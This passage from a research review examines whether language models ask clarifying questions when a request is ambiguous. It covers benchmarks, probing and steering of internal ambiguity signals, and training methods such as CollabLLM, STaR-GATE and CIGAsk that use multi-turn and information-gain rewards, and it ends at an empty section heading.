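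An agent could search the filings, ask the user yes-or-no questions, or answer. GPT-4o asked at least one question on 99.4% of the tasks and GPT-5 on 98.8%. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the option of asking for clarification on 200 AmbigQA questions, it asked on only 2.5% of them. The ambiguity may have been more obvious in the financial questions, but the domain and format also changed, so this contrast alone cannot show that doubt caused the difference. The financial benchmark also contains no clear questions, so it cannot measure a selectivity gap.

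Asking led GPT-5 to the intended answer on only 20.2% of tasks and GPT-4o on 4.6%. When Wang and colleagues supplied the missing detail and a passage containing both figures, the models' accuracy rose to 95.4% and 93.1%. Making the models ask four questions did not help, and GPT-5's accuracy fell to 1.5%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models ask about the right thing but fail to use the reply. GPT-4o's results support this because in 87% of its errors after asking, it gave no definite answer, for example by asking for the exact period after the user had already responded. For GPT-5, poor questions could explain many of the failures. According to a classifier, GPT-5 mentioned the right kind of ambiguity 86% of the time, but only 6% of its first questions were mainly about that ambiguity. Many focused on the reporting period instead. If a question combines the period, the segment and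 the accounting basis, the agent can't tell from a "no" which part was wrong.

The task is also hard for people. Two annotators with financial training, who could ask one yes-or-no question per item, reached 30.0% on a subset of 50.

Eleven of the sixteen models tested were no more accurate when they could ask questions as well as search. GPT-4o scored 12.1% with search alone and 4.6% when it could also ask. By the value-of-information standard, a model that handles replies this badly is better off guessing, even when it really is uncertain about the user's intent.

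### Looking for ambiguity inside the network

A correct verdict, given when someone requests one, does not show that the model makes the same judgement while it is answering. Some researchers therefore examine the network directly. Their results bear on three claims that are easy to run together:

- Ambiguity is decodable, meaning that a researcher can read it from the network's internal state.
- The model uses that information, so changing it changes the output.
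- The information governs whether the model asks the user a question.

Each layer of a language model represents every token in a text (a word or part of a word) as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "ambiguous" if the total is high enough. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and test the probe on new ones. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about ambiguity, but the model may not use it.

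Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, trained probes on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with 91% to 97% accuracy on AmbigQA and a similar dataset. A few neurons out of thousands, sometimes just one, carried most of the signal. These scores are far above the 62% that the best models in Su and Cardie's tests achieved when they stated whether a question was ambiguous.

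The probes might be detecting question length, so their accuracy doesn't establish that the models have a very accurate estimate of ambiguity that is missing from their replies. Clear questions in such datasets tend to be longer because they include the date or place that the ambiguous ones leave out. Zhang and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in a question, and language models often have a few activations that are enormous at the first token whatever the text. The average of such an activation is about twice as high for a 10-token question as for a 20-token one, so a probe could infer length from a single averaged activation. This would also explain why the same few activations ranked highest on both datasets. A test with questions of equal length could check this.

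Wang and colleagues looked for ambiguity in four open Qwen models. They took the activations at the final token of each financial question, and again after adding the missing detail. The difference between the two averages gives an "ambiguity direction":

ambiguity direction = average activations for the question alone − average activations for the question plus the missing detail

The two kinds of input separated most strongly along this direction in the last few layers. In the two larger models, a probe could also classify the unclear part as either the company or the financial metric. Its accuracy was 80%, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common type.

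Wang and colleagues name several controls that this evidence still lacks. One is to add neutral context, meaning text of similar length that leaves the question ambiguous, such as the address of the company's head office. If this moves the activations just as far, the direction reflects added text and not resolved ambiguity. Another is a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in the question, not the network's activations. If it also reaches 80%, the probe may be detecting vocabulary. A third is to train the probe on some companies and test it on others, so that it cannot rely on memorised company names. The last is causal steering, which changes the activations to test whether the model's behaviour changes.

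Other results from Wang and colleagues show that decodability is a poor predictor of whether a model asks a question. The probes were best at identifying ambiguity about when a company counts revenue as earned, which no model in the benchmark ever asked about. The benchmark has only nine such questions, though, and a probe might identify them from the word "revenue". In Qwen models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, decodability was about the same at every size, although the larger models were much better at asking about the right kind of ambiguity. Fine-tuning a model to do this did not change decodability. Wang and colleagues infer that the models represent the ambiguity but do not act on it. But the results would look much the same if the probes were detecting words that have little to do with the model's estimate of what the user wants.

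### Does the signal control the question?

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers can change the activations while it runs. They often do this with a steering vector, which they calculate as the difference between the average activations for two sets of examples. They then add a multiple of it to the activations in one or more layers:

new activations = old activations + strength × steering vector

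A positive strength should make the model behave as if the input were more ambiguous, and a negative strength as if it were less ambiguous. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, made such vectors from 907 pairs of similarly worded sentences. For example, "John and Anna are married" leaves open whether they are married to each other, while "John and Anna are both married" is meant to settle it. The similar wording makes length and vocabulary less of a problem than in the probe studies.

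Nikas and colleagues asked models whether a sentence was ambiguous and measured how far steering vectors moved the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The vectors had a stronger effect on ambiguous sentences than on clear ones, though Nikas and colleagues describe it as weak. They also chose the layer where this difference was largest, so some of it may be due to that choice.

In one example, the question was when the current Dalai Lama was born. The unsteered model correctly described it as unambiguous. With the vector added, the model called the wording slightly ambiguous and justified this by inventing a fifteenth Dalai Lama, born in 1965.

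This is some evidence for the second claim, that models use the information, at least when they have to judge ambiguity. Nikas and colleagues caution that they may not have isolated ambiguity, and they did not compare it with general uncertainty or difficulty. They also did not test whether steering makes a model ask the user a question.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to the third claim. They shifted models from direct answers to "abstention" by changing the few activations their probes had identified. But abstention includes refusals as well as clarifying questions, and a refusal isn't an attempt to find out what the user means. They also built their steering vector by comparing clear questions with ambiguous ones on which the model had already abstained. The vector may therefore encode a general tendency to abstain as well as any information about ambiguity.

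Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *AmbiSteer*, which studied clarifying questions in three models that answer questions about images. For example, "What is the man holding?" is ambiguous if the picture shows several men. They derived a steering vector from pairs of replies to the same question, one asking which man was meant and the other picking one. The vector therefore represents the act of asking, not the ambiguity of the request. In the layers they steered, it separated the two kinds of reply with at least 99% accuracy.

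Although the direction was almost perfectly decodable, adding it as a steering vector had little effect on its own. All three models still asked for clarification on fewer than 20% of ambiguous questions. Qwen3-VL did so on 3% with steering alone, 44% with only a prompt to ask for clarification if the question was unclear, and 92% with both.

Combining the prompt with steering also made the models ask about clear images. Riedler and colleagues corrected this by using a separate probe to predict whether each question was ambiguous. The probe was right 77% of the time on this task. Their program steered the model towards asking when the probe predicted ambiguity and away from asking otherwise. Together with a second task, in which the models had to list an answer for each possible person or object, this raised the share of inputs handled appropriately from 59% to 77%.

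The improvement shows that the decoded information is useful for deciding when to ask. But the program made that decision, so we can't conclude that the models use the same information when they ask without help. They might use it to some extent, and strong steering could have overwhelmed the effect. A better test would keep the request the same and steer with a vector for ambiguity, like the one Nikas and colleagues made. If the model then asked more often, and asked which reading the user meant instead of refusing, that would be evidence for the third claim.

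## Training on what happens later in the conversation

Su and Cardie suspect, but have not tested, that helpfulness ratings teach models to guess. A more specific version of this idea concerns when people give those ratings. Raters usually read a conversation and pick the better of two possible next replies, without seeing the rest of the conversation. A direct answer is complete at that point, but a clarifying question has so far only made more work for the user. Its benefit comes two messages later, when the assistant uses the user's reply to give an answer.

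### How rating single replies can discourage questions

Suppose people who send "Who played Annie?" are equally likely to mean the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film. One candidate reply names the 1982 actress and the other asks which film the user means. The name the user wanted scores 1, anything else scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1.

| What the rater judges | Names the 1982 actress | Asks which film |
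|---|---|---|
| The reply alone, with one film in mind | 0.33 on average | −0.1 |
| The reply alone, accepting any film | 1 | −0.1 |
| The whole conversation, with one film in mind | 0.33 on average | 0.9 |

The middle row may be the most realistic for ordinary rating work. The rater usually did not write the request, so a reply that is true of one film can look correct. Developers use such ratings to train a reward model, which predicts the replies people would prefer and supplies the reward when the assistant is trained. If clarifying questions lose most comparisons, the assistant learns to ask fewer of them, though its estimate of what the user wants may stay the same.

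The argument assumes that raters don't look ahead. If a rater with one film in mind imagined the rest of the conversation and gave the question more than 0.43 for its future benefit, they would prefer the question to the guess. But a rater who accepts any film would still prefer the answer, because they already give it the full score.

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues present this explanation as a conjecture in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*. They argue that raters rarely see conversations where a chatbot asks a question and then uses the reply, and that raters may find an attempted answer more helpful than a question even when the answer is wrong or wordy. They add that raters may have different tastes from users and may, for example, like long answers that cover every possibility, which users then have to read. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) offer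 much the same explanation in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* and say that they "speculate".

There is less evidence for it than its popularity suggests. Herlihy and colleagues used a language model to classify 600 real chatbot queries and found that more than 23% lacked a detail needed for a good answer. GPT-4 usually answered these directly. In a simulated film-recommendation task, having GPT-4 ask a few questions first led to better recommendations when the request gave few details. When a system message told GPT-4 to ask about important missing details and otherwise to answer, it asked questions on vague requests and answered detailed ones. Telling it only to consider whether it had enough information changed little.

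GPT-4 could therefore have served these simulated users better by asking clarifying questions, which it was able to do. But Herlihy and colleagues did not compare it with a version from before preference training, so their results don't show where its habit of guessing came from. Ratings of single replies may not be the only cause, because text-davinci-002 learned from human demonstrations and still almost never asked.

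*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier version of *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* for a negative correlation between preference training and a model's attempts to ask follow-up questions. This is closer to a before-and-after comparison, but many follow-up questions are not clarifying questions, and preference training also changes a model in other ways. A better test would train two copies of one model on the same requests, scoring one on its immediate reply and the other on the rest of the conversation.

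### Letting simulated users answer the question

Zhang and colleagues changed when the rating happens. They used search queries for which several annotators had written answers, and treated each distinct answer as a user who wanted that answer. For "Who played Annie?" there would be three users, one per film. Their procedure for labelling a query has four steps:

1. A model proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
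2. A user simulator, a second model that is told the answer each user wants, replies to each question on that user's behalf.
3. Another model answers the query again, using the simulated reply.
4. A program scores each question by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted, and scores the direct answer by the share of users it already satisfies.

In the Annie example, a good question scores 3/3 and a direct answer 1/3. If the query has only one reading and the model knows the answer, both score 1/1, and a tie goes to the direct answer. A question scores badly if the model cannot use the user's reply. Zhang and colleagues trained on the resulting pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model.

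The experiments used three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and 1,960 questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the wanted answers that a system found with the share of its own answers that were right.

| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained by imitation only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
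| Always asks, single-reply reward model ranked its questions | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, final answers ranked its questions | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on final answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Ranking questions by the final answers they led to worked better than ranking them with a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-reply comparisons. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis, but the reward model only ranked questions against other questions. The result may mean that the model is poor at identifying useful questions, but it doesn't show whether the model scores answers higher than questions.

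The gains on clear questions are harder to interpret. With Llama 2, always asking raised F1 from 25.4 to 38.3 on questions with a single answer, a slightly larger gain than on ambiguous ones, even though there was no intent to clarify. This is probably because the simulated user knows the answer. Zhang and colleagues removed replies that contained it, but the remaining replies can still hint at it.

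One of their training examples shows how this might work. The query asks for the original singer of "How Am I Supposed to Live Without You", and the clarifying question is whether the user means the singer who first recorded the song or the one who popularised it, which the word "original" had already settled. GPT-4 wrote the question to separate two answers that Llama 2 had produced, Laura Branigan and Michael Bolton, so the question reflects Llama 2's knowledge uncertainty. Real people who ask trivia questions usually don't know the answer, so they could not give such hints.

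The system that chooses whether to ask shows how much the models learned about ambiguity from the training. The Llama 2 version asked on 56% of questions, and its choices agreed with the human ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time. Asking on a random 56% of questions gave 52.1% agreement. For Llama 3 and Gemma, agreement was 54.0% and 54.3%, compared with 51.1% and 52.1% for random choices. If these figures cover the whole test set, the Llama 2 version asked on about 58% of ambiguous questions and 53% of clear ones, a selectivity gap of about 5 points. The gaps for the other two models are between 4 and 6 points.

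Zhang and colleagues reply that they meant to train the model to ask when asking helps, which is not the same as when people find a question ambiguous. They also measured how well the model decided to answer directly when the question was clear and its answer would be correct. The Llama 2 version scored 61.9%, against 55.4% for random choices. A separate classifier trained on the ambiguity labels agreed with them more often (59.0%) but led to slightly worse final answers. So the model may have learned something about when it is likely to be wrong. But a reward for correct final answers does not distinguish doubt about the user's intent from doubt about the facts, especially when the simulated user can help with both.

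### CollabLLM and the multi-turn reward

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations about writing, coding and mathematics. Their multi-turn reward scores a reply by the average quality of the conversations that could follow it:

reward(reply) = average over simulated futures of [task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity]

To estimate the average, a program simulates three continuations of the conversation after the reply, each at most two turns long. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and has access to a goal that the assistant cannot see. The program scores each resulting conversation and averages the scores.

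The task success score compares the final product with a reference. For documents, the score is BLEU, which measures how much wording the text shares with a target article. For code, it is whether the program passes its tests, and for mathematics, it is whether a language model judges the final answer correct.

The length penalty is the number of tokens in the conversation multiplied by a factor λ, up to a maximum of 1. The factor is 0.0005 for code and mathematics and 0.0001 for documents. Interrupting the user adds no separate penalty. In a coding conversation, a question and reply totalling 40 tokens add 0.02, while a 400-token program based on a wrong guess adds 0.2. The length penalty can therefore be lower when the model asks than when it guesses.

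Interactivity is a score from 0 to 1 that a language model gives the conversation for qualities such as engagement.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 500 simulated conversations per task. At each turn, GPT-4o had written several candidate replies, which were ranked by reward. The researchers trained one version of the model to imitate the best replies and another with DPO on pairs of better and worse replies. They then continued training both versions online, one with DPO and the other with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In online training, the model generated new replies and the program scored them with new simulations.

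The table shows the online DPO version, the original model, and the original model with a prompt to be proactive and ask clarifying questions.

| Task and measure | Original | Original with prompt | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Documents: interactivity (%) | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Documents: thousands of tokens | 2.49 | 2.18 | 2.00 |
| Code: tests passed (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
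| Code: interactivity (%) | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Code: thousands of tokens | 1.59 | 1.51 | 1.31 |
| Mathematics: accuracy (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Mathematics: interactivity (%) | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |
| Mathematics: thousands of tokens | 3.40 | 2.90 | 2.37 |

Wu and colleagues report average relative improvements of 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity over the prompted model. In absolute terms, task success rose by 2 to 4 points and interactivity by 14 to 30 points. On 200 mathematics problems, a 4-point rise in task success means 33 correct answers instead of 25.

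Wu and colleagues came close to testing the single-reply hypothesis in an experiment on the document task. They trained some versions of the model on rewards for the immediate reply and others on rewards that extended one, two or three turns ahead. The versions trained on the longer rewards produced better documents, had shorter conversations and scored higher on interactivity. One of the immediate rewards had the same three components as the multi-turn reward, so the difference between those versions comes from how far ahead the reward extended. This supports the hypothesis, although the raters were programs and the experiment measured interactivity rather than the ask rate.

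In one coding example, a simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote one that also removed common words, which the user hadn't requested, while CollabLLM asked which options the user wanted. A language model that judged only the immediate reply for helpfulness rated the original model's program above CollabLLM's questions. The multi-turn reward was much higher for the questions, because they led to a correct program within two or three turns.

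### What the interactivity score adds

When the reward includes the final result, a useful question already raises the reward by helping the task succeed. The interactivity score can add further reward for the question itself. Wu and colleagues' published rubric gives a conversation the top score of 3 if the assistant is very engaging and "asks all relevant questions", and a 1 if it asks few.

Suppose a coding request is clear and the model would write a correct program with or without asking a question. A short exchange about the user's preferences carries a penalty of 0.02. If the three marks map evenly onto the scale from 0 to 1, and the exchange raises the mark by one level, it adds 0.5 to the score. The model gains a net 0.48 from a question that made no difference to the program. A strict judge could refuse to credit the question, since relevance is part of the rubric, but the incentive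 to ask needlessly depends entirely on that judgement.

One reason to include the score is that a conversation can help people work out what they want to say in a piece of writing, and overlap with one target article measures that poorly. But the score also makes it harder to infer a model's doubt from its questions. Every multi-turn version in the experiment on horizons included it, so the results don't show how much of the change came from better final products and how much from direct credit for seeming engaged.

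### CollabLLM on ambiguous and clear questions

Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories in which some of the questions are ambiguous. In one story, a child visits the zoo with grandparents and then goes home. The question "Where did they go when they left?" could mean when they left the zoo or when the grandparents left the child. They had trained this version of CollabLLM only on coding conversations.

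| Model | Asks on ambiguous questions (%) | Asks on clear questions (%) | Selectivity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 16.3 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| CollabLLM | 52.8 | 27.7 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o | 15.4 | 4.4 | 11.0 |

Training nearly quadrupled the gap, but it also almost tripled the ask rate on clear questions, and some of the wider gap comes from asking more often. To estimate how much, suppose a model asks whenever an internal ambiguity score passes a threshold, and that the scores for ambiguous and clear questions follow bell curves of equal width. If the untrained model lowered its threshold until it asked on 27.7% of clear questions, it would ask on about 39% of ambiguous ones, a gap of about 12 points with no improvement in recognising ambiguity. CollabLLM's gap is twice that, so under these assumptions it did get better at telling ambiguous questions from clear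 ones. GPT-4o with a lower threshold would do about as well as CollabLLM.

The improvement carried over from coding to stories, which is some evidence that the model learned more than stock questions about code. But most of its clarifying questions were unnecessary. The F1 scores that Wu and colleagues report imply that about 12% of the test requests were ambiguous. If so, about 79% of CollabLLM's clarifying questions responded to clear requests, compared with 81% before training and 68% for GPT-4o. A clarifying question from CollabLLM would therefore give a user little reason to conclude that their request was ambiguous.

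Wu and colleagues publish a system prompt instructing the assistant to always ask when a message is unclear. If CollabLLM had this prompt in the test and the untrained model did not, the prompt would account for some of the difference between them.

### Learning what to ask and when to ask

STaR-GATE trains a language model to choose what to ask. Another language model plays a user with a detailed biography that is hidden from the questioning model. GPT-4 reads the biography and writes an ideal response to the user's request. The questioning model holds ten simulated conversations for each pairing of user and request, and a program keeps the conversation that makes the ideal response most probable. This probability score is close to the information-gain rewards used elsewhere. The questioning model then trains on the questions from the best conversations and on its own final responses.

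After two rounds of training, GPT-4 as judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original's on 72% of requests. When Andukuri and colleagues left the final responses out of the training, the model lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. The program sets how many questions each conversation contains, so the 72% doesn't measure whether the model can detect when a question is needed.

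The ideal responses are sometimes odd targets. For example, one user, an astrophysicist who sails and receives mysterious letters, wants advice on preparing for a job interview. GPT-4's ideal response mentions both the sailing and the letters. Asking the user about hobbies would make this response more probable, but few people seeking interview advice would want that question.

In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) used dataset labels to teach a model when to ask. Their method, action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), starts from conversations already labeled with whether the assistant should ask or answer at each turn. The model writes its own reply. If it chooses the wrong action, the reply becomes a negative example for DPO. If it chooses correctly, a simulated user continues the conversation, and the resulting conversation becomes a positive example only if the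 final answer is good enough.

With 50 training conversations about financial tables, removing the simulated conversations from this method lowered the score for choosing whether to ask only slightly, from 82.2 to 81.4, but lowered the score for answers given after a question from 57.2 to 50.1. So the model learned when to ask mainly from the labels, and the simulated conversations mainly taught it to use the reply. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the labels are right, and that noisy labels could teach a model to ask unnecessary questions.

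The labels did not work equally well on every task. For one database task, Chen and colleagues altered clear requests to make them ambiguous. Even a model trained only to imitate 250 conversations made the right choice 99.8% of the time, possibly because the alterations left an easy pattern to detect. On Abg-CoQA, ACT's accuracy was between 84.7% and 88.0%, while a model that never asked would get about 88%.

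### From simulated users to real ones

All of these methods use simulated users who answer when asked. Herlihy and colleagues point out that their simulation assumes people will put up with questions and reveal their preferences truthfully, which can make asking look more useful than it is. They also note that their simulated user could not supply some details that a real person could, which has the opposite effect.

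If a share q of users in the Annie example leave instead of answering, asking earns 0.9 − q rather than 0.9. With three equally likely films, asking is still better than guessing until q reaches 0.57. But if one film has a probability of 80%, a guess earns 0.8, so asking is worse once more than 10% of users leave. A model trained with users who never leave will therefore ask too often when it is moderately unsure, even if its estimates of what people want are accurate.

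In CollabLLM's document task, the instructions tell the simulated user to save effort by making vague or incomplete demands early in the conversation. A model trained this way rarely sees a complete opening request, so it can learn that asking early nearly always helps, without learning to detect ambiguity.

A model can also adapt to one simulated user. STaR-GATE's 72% win rate came from conversations with the same simulated user as in training. With two other models simulating the user, the best rates were 65% and 62%. Since 50% would mean no improvement, about a third to a half of the advantage disappeared when only the simulated user changed. To reduce this risk, Zhang and colleagues used different simulated users for training and testing.

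Experiments with a cooperative simulator therefore support the claim that the trained model's questions lead to better results if users know what they want and answer readily. They can't show how often real users want clarifying questions.

Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM with real people by paying 201 online workers to write a blog post, story or personal statement with CollabLLM, the original model or the prompted one. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people finished 10.4% faster than with the original model. Among CollabLLM's users, 56.9% gave the highest ratings for document quality, compared with 39.3% of the original model's users. The percentages imply groups of about 60 people, and chance alone would produce a difference in quality ratings this large about one time in twenty.

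The study shows that the model can work with replies from real people, but its instructions made participants behave much like the simulated users. Participants wrote notes about their plans beforehand, and Wu and colleagues told them not to paste in all the notes at once, to answer the assistant's questions, and to continue for at least eight exchanges. Ordinary users haven't agreed to any of this. Even so, one of the paid workers complained that CollabLLM had asked for information they had already given it, which is the behaviour Kirchhof and colleagues warned about.

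## Rewarding a question for the information it brings

A question about something the user has already said brings no new information. A multi-turn reward penalises such a question only indirectly, because the question lengthens the conversation without improving the result. An information-gain reward scores the question itself by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer or intent. This appears to reward resolving doubt, so models trained on it are a natural place to look for questions driven by uncertainty.

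### Information gain over possible intents

The calculation starts from entropy, which measures how widely a probability distribution is spread:

entropy = − sum over intents of P(intent) × ln P(intent)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. If "Who played Annie?" is equally likely to refer to each of the three films, the entropy is ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

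The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy after the reply, with each possible reply weighted by its probability. "Which film do you mean?" removes all the uncertainty and gains 1.10 nats. The answer to "Do you mean the 1982 film?" is yes a third of the time, which leaves no uncertainty, and no otherwise, which leaves two films and 0.69 nats, so the expected gain is 0.64 nats. "Would you like her full name?" gains nothing, because the reply doesn't depend on the film. Unlike the value of information, this measure counts any reduction in uncertainty, even one that would not change what the model does.

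Real requests have too many possible intents to list, so developers approximate the information a question brings. *CLAIM* (2026) describes a method that has several models answer a query, groups their answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. It repeats this with a simulated reply to each candidate question and keeps the question that reduces entropy most as training data. The score mixes intent uncertainty with knowledge uncertainty. A question would also get the highest possible score if the simulated reply led every model to the same wrong answer.

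When the training data includes the correct answer, a simpler score avoids the second problem:

information gain = ln P(correct answer, with the user's reply) − ln P(correct answer, without it)

If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A misleading reply gives a negative gain. The average gain over many users equals the expected information gain if the model's probabilities match how often users mean each thing and how they reply. The gain depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.04 also gives 1.39 nats, although the model would probably still answer wrongly.

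### How CIGAsk scores a question

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses this score in CIGAsk, a training method. The main test is PACIFIC, a dataset of questions about company tables and reports in which people have labelled each question as ambiguous or clear. The models are Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. At each step, the model can think, ask a clarifying question or give its answer, with a limit of three clarifying questions.

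GPT-4o plays the user, with access to what the user meant. Under its instructions, it must not state figures, must limit each reply to the one detail the model asked about, and must push back on vague questions. These rules should reduce hints about the answer, which may have inflated the scores in Zhang, Knox and Choi's experiments.

The reward has three parts. The final answer earns between 0 and 1 for how many words it shares with the correct one. Each question earns 0.3 times its information gain in nats, with the gain limited to between −0.5 and 2.0. The rise from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore earns about 0.42. Finally, a bonus depends on the human label:

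| Human label | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

A frozen copy of the starting model computes both probabilities in the information gain. Both calculations include the question and differ only in the reply, so hinting at the answer in the question's wording adds nothing to the reward.

The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes five attempts at each query. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards, and then makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable. The model can therefore learn from the label bonus only when some of the five attempts ask a question and others don't.

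CIGAsk handles the information-gain rewards separately, comparing each question's reward only with those of the other questions in its group. Information gain can therefore favour "Which year?" over "Could you give more context?", but it can't directly favour asking over answering. A question whose information gain is average for its group gets no reinforcement from this reward, however useful the reply was.

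Before reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues trained the model to imitate about 1,300 conversations built around clarification, but it still asked no questions on the test queries. When they instead prompted the original 7-billion-parameter model to choose between asking and answering, it asked a question on 32.9% of ambiguous queries and 41.0% of clear ones, a selectivity gap of −8 points. Any useful selectivity in the final model must therefore have come from the rewards.

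### What the labels taught and what information gain taught

Li and colleagues retrained the 7-billion-parameter model in three versions, one without the label bonus, one without the information gain, and one without either. The last column is the average score of final answers that followed a question.

| Version | Asks on ambiguous queries (%) | Asks on clear queries (%) | Selectivity gap (points) | Answer score after asking |
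|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.3 | 26.0 | 61.3 | 76.8 |
| Without label bonus | 17.1 | 3.6 | 13.5 | 73.3 |
| Without information gain | 76.3 | 16.7 | 59.6 | 70.0 |
| Without either | 8.7 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 65.7 |

Removing the label bonus cuts the gap by 48 points, while removing the information gain cuts it by less than 2. Under the bell-curve assumption used above for CollabLLM, the version without the bonus would ask on about 58% of ambiguous queries if its threshold were lowered until it asked on 26% of clear ones. The full method asks on 87%, so the bonus made the model better at telling the two kinds apart as well as readier to ask.

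The information-gain reward mainly improved what the model asked. It raised the answer score after a question by about 7 points, with or without the bonus, though this is not a clean comparison because the versions ask on different queries. The effect was much larger in the 3-billion-parameter model. Versions of that model with and without the reward asked at similar rates, but answers after a question scored 63.3 with it and close to zero without it.

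In one example, a user asks for the operating loss carryforward, but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked for more context, received a reworded version of the query and answered 131,028. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant, was told 2019 and gave the correct figure, 73,260.

The two rewards overlap. Without the label bonus, about twice as many of the model's questions failed, because the model answered its own question in the same turn or restated the query instead of asking anything. Rewarding information gain also made the model ask more often on both kinds of query, probably because better questions lead to better final answers, so asking brings a higher reward for the final answer.

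Despite the large gap, the model's questions are not a reliable sign of ambiguity. About 16% of PACIFIC queries are ambiguous. In a set of 1,000 PACIFIC queries, the full method would ask a question on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. Only about 39% of its questions would be on ambiguous queries, compared with about 47% for the version without information gain.

The bonus itself may be part of the reason. Asking instead of answering gains 0.6 on an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 on a clear one, so the loss from two needless questions equals the gain from one needed question (though GRPO weakens this imbalance by dividing by the spread). But other models trained with the same rewards asked far fewer needless questions. Gemma-2-9B asked on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and 3.1% of clear ones, and Zephyr-7B on 71.2% and 4.4%. By the same calculation, 83% and 76%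 of their questions would fall on ambiguous queries. The 39% therefore applies to one Qwen model, not to the method in general.

Li and colleagues also used a single random seed throughout, so their results don't show how much the figures would vary if the training were repeated. When they used a bonus of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the full method's overall answer score dropped from 79.5 to 70.3, below the 74.4 of the version without information gain. Either the method is very sensitive to this setting or scores vary a good deal from run to run. The 48-point effect of the labels on the gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but the 7-point effect on answers might be due to chance.

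Since the model learned when to ask from labels, the timing of its questions is weak evidence that it is uncertain about what the user wants. On PACIFIC, a model could match many labels by relying on cues, for example by asking whenever the table covers two years and the query names neither. Li and colleagues suggest replacing the human labels with a measure of how much the model's own sampled answers disagree. That would tie the timing to the model's uncertainty, though not specifically to uncertainty about what the user wants.

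One result suggests that the model learned from more than labels. When Li and colleagues trained with a small Qwen model as the simulated user, only one of eight replies they checked matched what the user meant. For example, when asked which expense was meant, the simulator answered research and development, but the hidden intent was selling and administrative costs. The trained model asked questions on only 46.2% of ambiguous queries. The label bonus rewarded those questions as much as before, so the model probably asked less often because the replies helped so little.

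### Whose probabilities count

In another version of CIGAsk, the model in training, rather than the frozen copy, scored its own questions. It asked a question on 23.3% of ambiguous queries and had a gap of 13.5 points. Its answers after a question scored 35.9 instead of 76.8.

Li and colleagues attribute this to drift. The reward for the same question and reply changes as the model changes. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 without the reply and 0.8 with it. If training raises the probability without the reply to 0.6 and the other stays at 0.8, the gain falls from 1.39 nats to 0.29.

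However, if a model asks because it is uncertain, the reward for a question should fall once the model can predict the answer. Using a frozen copy to compute the reward makes training more stable, but it rewards questions that would inform an earlier version of the model. The trained model may be uncertain about different things and may no longer need that information.

### Asking on unfamiliar questions

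Li and colleagues also tested the trained model on 500 questions from each of two trivia-style datasets it had not trained on. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 9.4% of the NQ Open questions. They take these low rates as a sign that the model is still selective about when it asks on new material.

Neither test used ambiguity labels, so the results give no selectivity gap, and a low ask rate could equally mean that the model missed ambiguous questions. NQ Open is drawn from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries. In AmbigNQ, which draws on the same collection, 79% of questions are labeled "ambiguous". If even a third of the NQ Open questions are ambiguous by that standard, the model failed to ask about most of the ambiguous ones.

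The examples are mixed too. "Which year are you asking about?" is a reasonable reply to a query about who won an Oscar "this month", but it is also very close to the question the model learned to ask about company tables. For a trivia question about a gangster in Alcatraz, the model asked whether the user meant the gangster due for release in November 1939, without identifying a second way to read the question.

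### Three other ways to reward a question

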